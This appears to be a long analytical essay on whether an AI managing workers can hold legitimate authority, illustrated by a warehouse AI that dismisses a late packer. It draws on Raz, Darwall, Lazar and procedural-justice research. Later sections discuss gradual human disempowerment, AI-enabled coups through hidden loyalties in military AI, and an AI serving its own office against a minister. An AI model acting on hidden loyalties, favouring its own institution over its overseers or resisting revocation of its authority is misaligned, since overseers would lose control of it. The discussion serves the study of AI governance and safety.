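Suppose an AI manages the packers in a warehouse. Under the staff handbook, anyone who has had a written warning and then arrives more than ten minutes late five times in three months loses their job. After a warning, one packer is late that often because the bus company has cancelled her early bus. The AI counts her late arrivals correctly and dismisses her. She appeals, but the appeal goes to the same AI, which rechecks the gate records and confirms the dismissal. Now suppose the company adds a further appeal to its operations director, a human who can reinstate her. Philosophers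 would disagree about whether the AI ever had authority over her, and about how much difference the director makes.

### Deferring to whoever knows better

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asked what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Robert Paul Wolff, an American philosopher, thought nothing could, because people have a duty always to act on their own moral judgment. Raz replied that someone who insists on deciding everything for herself will sometimes act worse than someone who defers.

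He called his account the service conception of authority. Its core is the "normal justification thesis". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" if he treats A's directives as binding than if he tries to follow those reasons directly. The directives should rest on reasons that B already has. They also pre-empt some of those reasons, so B acts on the directive instead of weighing them.

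The packer has reasons to arrive at a particular time whatever anyone tells her. She has agreed to work a shift, and her colleagues can't start the packing line without her. But she doesn't know when the lorries are due, and the AI does. Suppose the line needs her at either six or seven each morning. The AI picks the right hour on 95 per cent of mornings, she would pick it on 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI is right and she is wrong on

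0.95 × 0.20 = 19 per cent of mornings,

and she is right and the AI is wrong on

0.05 × 0.80 = 4 per cent.

So when they disagree, the AI is right 19 times out of 23. If she overrides it whenever she disagrees, she is right on 80 per cent of mornings, the same as she would be without a manager. Raz wanted the directive to replace her own weighing of the reasons because she would lose much of the benefit if she treated it as just one more consideration.

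Some critics say it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz answered that people should override a directive only when it is clearly mistaken. If the AI tells the packer to come in on a day when the building is locked, she can stay home without reconsidering every other shift.

Simon's zone of acceptance describes what subordinates do, whereas Raz described when they would be right to do it, though the behavior looks much the same from outside.

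The normal justification thesis does not require an authority to be human or conscious. An AI with a good enough record could satisfy it, but Raz held that an authority binds only the people who would do better by following it, and only on matters where they would. So a veteran packer who can tell from the weather which lorries will be late might have no duty to follow the AI's timetable.

The company could reply that the veteran still needs to arrive when everyone else does. Raz thought that securing coordination is a major part of what makes political authorities legitimate. Star and Delmas (2011) explain in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that he therefore doubted a government could be legitimate unless people already largely obeyed it. If the same is true of a warehouse, acceptance helps justify the AI's authority, because a rota that nobody follows gives the packer no reason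 to turn up at six.

### What Raz's conditions leave out

Raz added an independence condition, which excludes from authority those matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a team of government psychologists who could choose a man's friends better than he would. Similarly, the AI might be right that the packer should move closer to the warehouse, but that decision is hers. Her manager's authority also has a limited scope. An order to use one packing method can displace her view that another is faster, but it does not displace her reason to refuse if the method is dangerous.

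Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a requirement Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that people may be unable to judge the performance of a system far more capable than they are. The packer, though, can assess the model without understanding it, because she sees at six whether there is anything to pack. She would find it much harder to assess an AI that decides on promotions, because nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done.

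Raz's service conception of authority fits the instruction to come at six better than it fits her dismissal. The instruction helps her act on reasons she already has, but the dismissal mainly serves the employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the power to impose duties from the justification for enforcing them. Raz could therefore hold that she ought to have arrived at six without holding that the AI was entitled to sack her.

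### The standing to demand

A person can have good reason to obey people who have no right to command him. The philosopher Thomas Christiano imagined that the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he knows he would run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. Following their orders helps him act on his own reasons, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which is hard to believe.

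Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, thinks such cases reveal a mistake in Raz's approach. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he argues that the fact that people would do better by obeying someone is a reason "of the wrong kind" for that person to have authority over them. In his best example, a client would make more money by following every instruction from her financial adviser. If she ignores the instructions, she may be foolish, but she has not wronged the adviser, who has no standing to demand that she comply.

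A sergeant has the standing to order a private to do push-ups. *The Second Person Standpoint*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that a private who ignores a valid order not only makes a mistake but also in some sense wrongs the sergeant, to whom he is accountable. For Darwall, someone who makes a demand presupposes that both parties are free, rational and able to answer for what they do. Authority is therefore a relationship between two parties, and one party's superior knowledge can't create it.

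The warehouse AI resembles the adviser more than the sergeant. It may be excellent at choosing start times, but the packer doesn't wrong it by arriving late, at least if it has no interests she could harm. If it miscounts, she can't hold it responsible either. It can generate an apology, but it loses nothing by apologizing. Earp and colleagues compare such a system to a child who orders her older siblings about. The siblings may play along, but they have no obligation to obey if authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility. AI systems arguably lack that capacity too, though Earp and colleagues leave open whether authority requires it. An AI that could understand blame and answer for its conduct would weaken Darwall's case, but nobody has shown that any current system can.

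The adviser example did not persuade Raz. He replied that a duty is a reason that applies to someone whatever she wants, and that it can exist without anyone else having a right to its performance. On this view, the packer can have a duty to come at six without owing it to the AI. Nathan Adams proposed a compromise that keeps Raz's test but also requires an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with giving orders. An AI could perhaps be trustworthy, but whether it could recognise that responsibility depends on what counts as recognising one.

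The disagreement makes little difference to when the packer should arrive, because even if the AI has no standing, she still owes it to her employer and her colleagues to be on time. It matters more after she has been late. On Darwall's view she must answer to somebody for her lateness, and when she appeals to the AI, she explains herself to something that can't be accountable to her in return. The operations director can be accountable to her, provided that he listens to her.

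Owens argues in *What Is the Problem with Authority* that when someone obeys a binding command, responsibility passes from the subordinate to the superior. Suppose an AI tells a packer to stack pallets four high and the stack falls on a colleague. If the AI can't bear the responsibility, either the company takes it or the packer keeps it, and she has good reason to find out which before she obeys.

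### Good decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argued that decisions by algorithm can lose legitimacy even when their results are good. He started from an old argument that if good results make decisions legitimate, and some people know best how to get them, those people should decide. The political philosopher David Estlund calls this the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Danaher replaced the expert in this argument with an algorithm. He thought people must also be able to understand and take part in the public decisions that affect them, and that the best algorithms may reason in ways no human can follow. He considered several remedies, including human review, and doubted that any would fully work.

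The packer can follow the AI's reasoning, because it only counted five late arrivals. Danaher's objection would apply if the AI had dismissed her for a low "reliability score" calculated from thousands of measurements, even if the score was a fairer guide to her work than her lateness. She also had no say in the rule, but neither do most employees of human managers, and Danaher was writing about public decisions, where people have a stronger claim to a say than they do in a warehouse.

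Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks that private power needs a similar justification when the stakes are high. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when those people can't do the same in return. Lazar asks what the power is for, how it is exercised and who has the right to exercise it. He argues that a good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another, so people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

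A company can presumably justify a punctuality rule, though not every such rule warrants dismissal as its penalty. The AI does well at first on the "how" question, because it applied a clear rule that the packer knew in advance, it treats everyone alike, and it can show her the gate records. Lazar also asks whether a small change in the data would have reversed the decision. If her fifth arrival was eleven minutes late, a small error in the gate clock might have led to her dismissal, so somebody should check the clock.

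The procedure fails because the appeal goes to the same AI. Lazar requires people to be able to contest decisions and hold those in power to the rules, and having the AI review its own records hardly allows either. A different AI might catch errors that the first one missed, but she would still have nobody to hold responsible. The director satisfies both requirements better if he can overrule the AI and has to explain why when he doesn't.

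To answer the "who" question, Lazar wants an audit trail that connects each decision to someone with the right to make it, and ultimately to the public. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables by computer and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, neither you nor anyone else can establish that the constable has authority, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to grant it. The packer's trail would run from the AI to the company, and from the company to the employment law that permits dismissals. A software supplier might complicate this trail. If it changed the definition of "late" from ten minutes to five, it could tighten discipline in every warehouse that used its product, without any employer or legislature deciding to.

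Lazar thinks those who hold power must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen which rules and evidence they used and who was responsible. They don't have to account for every calculation inside the model. In his view, they owe this explanation mainly to the political community, so an employer could satisfy much of the requirement by explaining how the system works in general, though the packer will probably care more about her own case.

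One might object that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a mysterious treatment that works over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that researchers can test the treatment in trials, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests align with theirs. An AI that sets start times could pass a similar trial, but one that dismisses people for how they might perform next year could not, because nobody will see how they would have performed. Those people also have less reason to trust the employer, whose interests differ from theirs.

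### Feeling fairly treated

Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, studied why people accept authority, rather than whether they should. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law, even after he allowed for their fear of punishment. Their view of legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they had got what they wanted. They cared about having a chance to state their case and about being treated neutrally and respectfully.

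Tyler relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and the correlation he found can't show that fair treatment made them more law-abiding. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the field in 2017 and concluded that researchers had not yet established the causal link. Still, Tyler's work suggests that the packer's colleagues might put up with a strict rule more readily if they saw her get a proper hearing.

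Survey experiments on AI decisions give this some support. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people to judge hypothetical decisions that companies made by algorithm. Notices about the algorithm did not generally make the decisions seem more legitimate. Offering an appeal made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate, but not enough to offset the use of an arbitrary factor such as the day of the week.

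Perceived fairness also depends on the kind of decision. Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018) found that people thought an algorithm and a human manager equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought the algorithm less fair at tasks that seemed to need human judgment, such as hiring and evaluating staff. Even when they rated the two equally fair, they attributed the human's fairness to the manager's authority and the algorithm's to its efficiency and objectivity. If workers think this way, an AI's authority over the rota may depend more on its performance than a human manager's does, and a few bad rotas could weaken it more.

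Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about decisions in the European Union. Respondents tended to see an AI system that decided alone as illegitimate. When politicians and AI decided together, respondents rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided by themselves. They were judging descriptions, so their answers show what people think of AI decisions in the abstract.

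An employer could also give workers a sense of fairness without giving them any power. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) had an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter decided, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, and others could not comment at all. Those who commented afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those who could not comment did, but less fair than those who commented beforehand did.

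A language model would be very good at this kind of hearing. It could let the packer talk about the bus for an hour, summarise her difficulties accurately, thank her for raising them and still confirm her dismissal. She might leave feeling better about the company than if a tired director had listened for five minutes and reinstated her. Her acceptance would therefore be poor evidence that the company had treated her justly.

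### Authority on loan from the company

The company might reply that all these tests are too strict for the AI. A human shift manager has no authority of her own either. The packers follow her instructions because the company appointed her, and they would have no duty to obey a stranger who gave the same ones. If the manager's authority comes from the organisation, the AI's can too. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) gives this reply some support, since it treats authority in law as always dependent on a rule that confers the power.

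This answers much of Darwall's objection. The demand to arrive at six is the company's, and the packer is accountable to the company and can hold it to account in court. A sergeant can give an order by radio without the radio needing any standing to give orders. Unlike a radio, the AI chooses the start time, but the company has authorised it to choose, as it would authorise a human manager.

The company can also point to the packer's consent, because she agreed to take its instructions when she took the job. That is a good argument if she knew about the AI then. If the company installed the AI later, it would have to argue that she consented by staying. David Hume rejected a similar argument about citizens, comparing them to a man who was carried aboard a ship and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A packer can leave more easily, but if she has rent to pay and no other job offers, her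 staying is weak evidence that she consented.

The reply is weakest against Raz, because appointment can give the AI the organisation's standing but cannot make it reliable. If the AI kept calling the packer in at six when the lorries came at nine, she might still have to turn up because of her contract, but deferring to the AI would not help her act better on her other reasons.

A human manager may also have made allowances that the company never wrote down. She would probably have heard about the cancelled bus and moved the packer's shift or excused a late arrival. The handbook's writers could make the rule strict because they expected managers to use judgment, so the rule becomes harsher when an AI applies it exactly as written. The company could tell the AI to consider excuses, although Luna's record shows how that can lead to too much leniency.

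The director therefore must do more than check the AI's arithmetic, which was correct. If the packer can appeal only to the AI, nobody at the company considers whether someone who has lost her bus should also be dismissed. The director can let her start her shift half an hour later, or explain to her why he won't.

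## Whether authority handed to AI could be taken back

The operations director can reinstate the packer whom the warehouse AI dismissed. To stop using the AI altogether, he would also need people who could do its work. How worrying that is depends on how powerful an AI could become, and one optimistic argument is that the limit is quite low.

### A ceiling on persuasion

According to this argument, an AI influences society by talking to people, so its power is limited by its ability to persuade them. Many of the people it convinced would still carry on as before, because persuasion often fails to change behaviour. A smoker, for example, can agree with a leaflet about quitting and keep smoking. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. Intentions changed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour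 changed by only 0.36.

This is a good argument about an AI that can only try to persuade people. An AI in a position of authority doesn't have to convince the people under it, just as the shop manager didn't have to convince the clerk. People who disapprove of the AI may still do what it tells them, so the gap between attitudes and behaviour then helps the AI.

Somebody has to give the AI its position and can take it away again if they still have the power to do so, just as Andon Labs could overrule Luna. This limit is looser than the first, because a board of directors has far fewer members than a workforce and may appoint an AI simply because it is cheap.

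Authority is formally revocable if the rules let somebody withdraw it, and practically revocable if that person could actually do so soon enough to matter and without consequences they would find unacceptable. Robodebt was formally revocable throughout, but the government took about five years from the first legal warning to end it.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if no AI tried to take control.

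The argument starts with competition. Suppose one warehouse company lets an AI choose suppliers and reroute lorries immediately, while its rival has a manager approve each change. If the AI's decisions are good, the rival must copy the arrangement or lose customers. A company can also run as many copies of an AI as it can afford, without paying them a minimum wage. People react before the AI arrives. A student who expects software to plan deliveries within ten years has little reason to train as a planner, and employers have little reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It makes delegation harder to avoid later, because fewer people can do the job.

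The next step concerns why institutions serve people at all. Voters and customers apply deliberate pressure, but Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people matters at least as much. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't neglect them entirely. Suppose it gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a tenth of workers stop working in protest. While the protest lasts, it loses

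0.60 × 0.10 = 6 per cent of its revenue.

If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and taxes on wages supply only 5 per cent of government revenue, a protest that cuts wage taxes by a tenth costs the government only 0.5 per cent of its revenue. The government then has much less reason to negotiate, even though the protesters are just as numerous and angry as before.

In the last step, people keep their formal powers, but those powers matter less and less. Elections continue and ministers still sign laws, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Oversight boards still meet, though they may need other AI systems to understand what they are overseeing. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in where society goes. In absolute disempowerment,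 people struggle to get food, energy or land because AI systems can outbid them.

When a government corrects problems in the economy, it can weaken voters' ability to correct the government. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, people keep an income, but they rely on the state for it, and the state no longer needs their work or their taxes.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the transfer of authority to AI as a build-up of many local, often rational delegations, and points out that humanity has no central authority. A company can stop using its AI scheduler, but nobody can revoke ten million such delegations together, and a company that revokes only its own may fall behind its competitors.

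The least certain step in the argument is the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can become less responsive to them. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, and it still is one. This suggests that established institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least for some decades.

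### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers and include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have since bargained and gone on strike over AI. He expects AI to lead to open conflict between a bloc of people whose living depends on it and a bloc of people who have lost work or autonomy because of it. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ.

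The machine-breakers are a weak example, since the machines stayed, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues had also considered revolt, and suggested that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. That is speculative, and it requires the state to have automated much of its policing before people objected.

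The point about different countries is stronger. A country that kept human administrators would show the others what they had given up, and could help train their staff. Competition might eventually force it to delegate to AI too, but inefficient states often survive for a long time, and voters sometimes choose to pay for things that make their economy less competitive.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper, raises a different objection. It argues that human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to an AI that faithfully served people could be a very good outcome, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. It also asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerged. If a government's AI did what officials wanted, those officials could presumably notice that they were losing influence and tell it to stop.

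Defenders of the disempowerment argument respond that a tax office might train its AI to serve the office itself, and the AI might then protect the office's budget and routines against the minister who nominally runs it. They also compare future politicians to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he does not control. Critics reply that kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradually, so the monarchy may, if anything, be a precedent for a takeover by force. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, and his opponents executed him in 1649. A revolution removed James II in 1688.

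The critics have the stronger historical argument, but the king's position still illustrates what the defenders fear. He has the formal right to refuse assent to a bill, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and one who tried it now would probably lose the right.

People's ability to respond to problems as they emerged would depend on what they could still do. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions which treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will keep bypassing it, and will become less able to exercise it each time. Eventually people would still vote and hold office but would lack the expertise to contest an AI's decisions. The paper concludes that this loss would be irreversible, which seems too strong, because people can relearn a skill if the records survive and someone has time to study them.

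*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation is not enough. By that standard, a country that needed ten painful years to rebuild its civil service would not be permanently disempowered.

### Coups without soldiers

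*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more abrupt loss of control. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discussed the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Today, someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out decrees, and any of them may refuse. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

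AI could remove that check. Davidson and his co-authors worry that a head of government might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company might instead build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is

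0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 12 per cent.

Suppose a plotter needs 20 officers to obey an order, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace the officers, the copies will probably all respond in the same way, so a 10 per cent chance that the model refuses leaves a chance of about 90 per cent that they all obey. The 12 per cent figure is only rough, because real officers watch each other and don't decide independently. But replacing them with copies still removes the variety that makes it hard for a plotter to rely on everyone.

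Kulveit and colleagues also think that soldiers' ability to refuse orders keeps governments in check, but in gradual disempowerment, power may pass to institutions that no human really directs. In a coup of this kind, the AI often serves a human ruler whom the public obeys, and it replaces the people who used to carry out the ruler's orders. The ruler could withdraw the AI's authority but doesn't want to, and a parliament that wanted to couldn't, because the security forces would no longer answer to it.

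One objection is that the ruler would also be taking a huge risk. With no human staff left to supervise the AI, he would have to trust it completely, and he might be unable to use his formal right to switch it off. If he kept enough people to supervise it, some of them might refuse to go along with the coup. These risks should deter a cautious plotter, but not all plotters are cautious, and an AI that disobeyed him after the coup would not necessarily return power to those he had taken it from.

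Developers could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. If the systems did so reliably, an automated army might be harder to use for a coup than a human one. Davidson and his co-authors similarly propose that AI developers set rules against such uses and audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Those measures have to be in place before the army depends on the AI, because afterwards the person they are meant to restrain may control the audits. An established democracy would probably have years to act, since no army can replace most of its soldiers overnight. But legislators who fear a rival army might agree to automate before settling the safeguards.

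### Knowing when to withdraw it

Someone with the right to revoke an AI's authority also needs to know when there is reason to use it. Governments already delegate to bodies that voters do not elect, such as central banks and regulators. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, this works because a legislature can monitor such a body, judge its performance and revoke its powers. An AI far more capable than the legislators might understand them much better than they understood it. If its economic forecasts looked wrong, it could give them a convincing explanation whether or not the forecasts were right. They could ask another AI, but they would need a way to judge that AI too.

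People can also miss an AI's mistakes because they have stopped checking, even when the AI is not especially capable. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Twenty-three per cent said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. Thirty-one per cent said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate.

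These AIs were subordinates. In the paper's example, an AI with a job title in the finance department can route invoices and request missing documents, but a human manager must approve every payment. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether people obey an AI. It is still relevant here because the manager who checks an AI's work is usually the person best placed to notice that the AI should no longer be doing it.

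About a week after the survey, the researchers gave managers five documents with deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review them. They told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. Across the 813 managers in the final sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes.

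Presenting the AI as an employee rather than a tool did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. Wiles and colleagues scored each review from 0 to 1, rewarding managers for finding real errors and penalising them for flagging things that were correct. In this subgroup, managers who thought an AI tool had written the drafts scored 0.44 on average. Those who thought an AI employee had written them scored about 0.07 lower, a drop of roughly 16 per cent. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Accuracy did not drop similarly when the drafts carried the human employee's name.

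The managers in this subgroup were also 22 percentage points more likely to request a further review when the drafts came from the AI employee, from a base of 50 per cent. The experiment paid managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, so those who had checked badly were right to ask, even though it could look like passing the work to somebody else.

If the subgroup made up 23 per cent of the final sample, it had only about 187 managers, or some 62 for each label. Organisations also choose whether to put AI on their charts, so those that do may differ in other ways. However, Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern. The March 2026 draft was marked preliminary, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the paper was published in July. Rogelberg (2026),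 in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, described the weaker checking without mentioning that it appeared only in this subgroup.

In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass mentions the limit and quotes a manager whose colleagues respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Kevin is an AI agent. Blaming Kevin might make it easier to remove, since nobody has to admit a mistake of their own. It might also stop people from asking who gave Kevin the work and whether they should take it back. The experiment did not test which of these happens.

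Wiles and colleagues borrow the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control that comes from having the information. A manager who signs ALEX-3's budgets after a quick look still has formal authority, but much of her real authority has moved to ALEX-3. She could take it back by reading the budgets properly, as long as she still knows how to spot a bad one.

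### The price of taking the work back

Suppose a supermarket chain has 200 branches, each with a person who writes the rota, and it gives the job to an AI. The AI's rotas turn out to cost the chain $500,000 a year more than human schedulers would, even after counting the schedulers' wages. The board plans three years ahead, so it will return to human schedulers if doing so costs less than

3 × $500,000 = $1.5 million.

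In the first year all 200 former schedulers still work in the branches. Preparing them to take over again costs $2,000 each, or $400,000 in total, so the board withdraws the AI's authority. Now suppose the problem appears in the eighth year instead. Only 20 of the former schedulers are left, and the chain must hire and train 180 new ones at $15,000 each. The cost is

20 × $2,000 + 180 × $15,000 = $2.74 million,

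and the board keeps the AI. Its legal right to withdraw the AI's authority is the same as before. But the faults would now have to cost about $913,000 a year before the board acted, compared with about $133,000 in the first year, so the chain will put up with almost seven times as much damage.

After eight years, the AI is in the same position as the tenured professor in the model of disobedience, whether or not it has any notion of being dismissed. The chain might buy a better AI for much less than $2.74 million, which would fix the rotas but leave the decisions with software. The chain could therefore dismiss any particular AI cheaply and still be unable to manage without one.

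Other organisations can also make an AI's authority harder to take back. Jedlička doubts that people would accept disempowerment quietly, but he describes how sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others make past choices hard to reverse. In his example, once most railway lines in a country use one gauge, a company that prefers another has to consider everyone else's track as well as its own. Similarly, if the chain's suppliers time their deliveries by exchanging data with its AI, going back to human schedulers means changing the suppliers' arrangements too.

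The chain could keep the cost of reversal down by leaving human schedulers in 20 branches from the start. Those schedulers could train staff in the other 180 branches when necessary, perhaps for $5,000 a branch instead of $15,000. Returning to human schedulers in the eighth year would then cost 180 × $5,000 = $900,000, and the board would approve it. The US Federal Aviation Administration responded to a similar problem in 2013, when it encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble.

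The 20 branches would also let the board compare the AI's rotas with human ones every week, so it might discover the fault long before the eighth year. But if the AI's rotas were good, the chain would be paying 20 people for work that its competitors got more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to drive people out of such jobs. A regulator could remove the disadvantage within one country by requiring every chain to keep some human schedulers, or to run its branches without the AI for one week a year.
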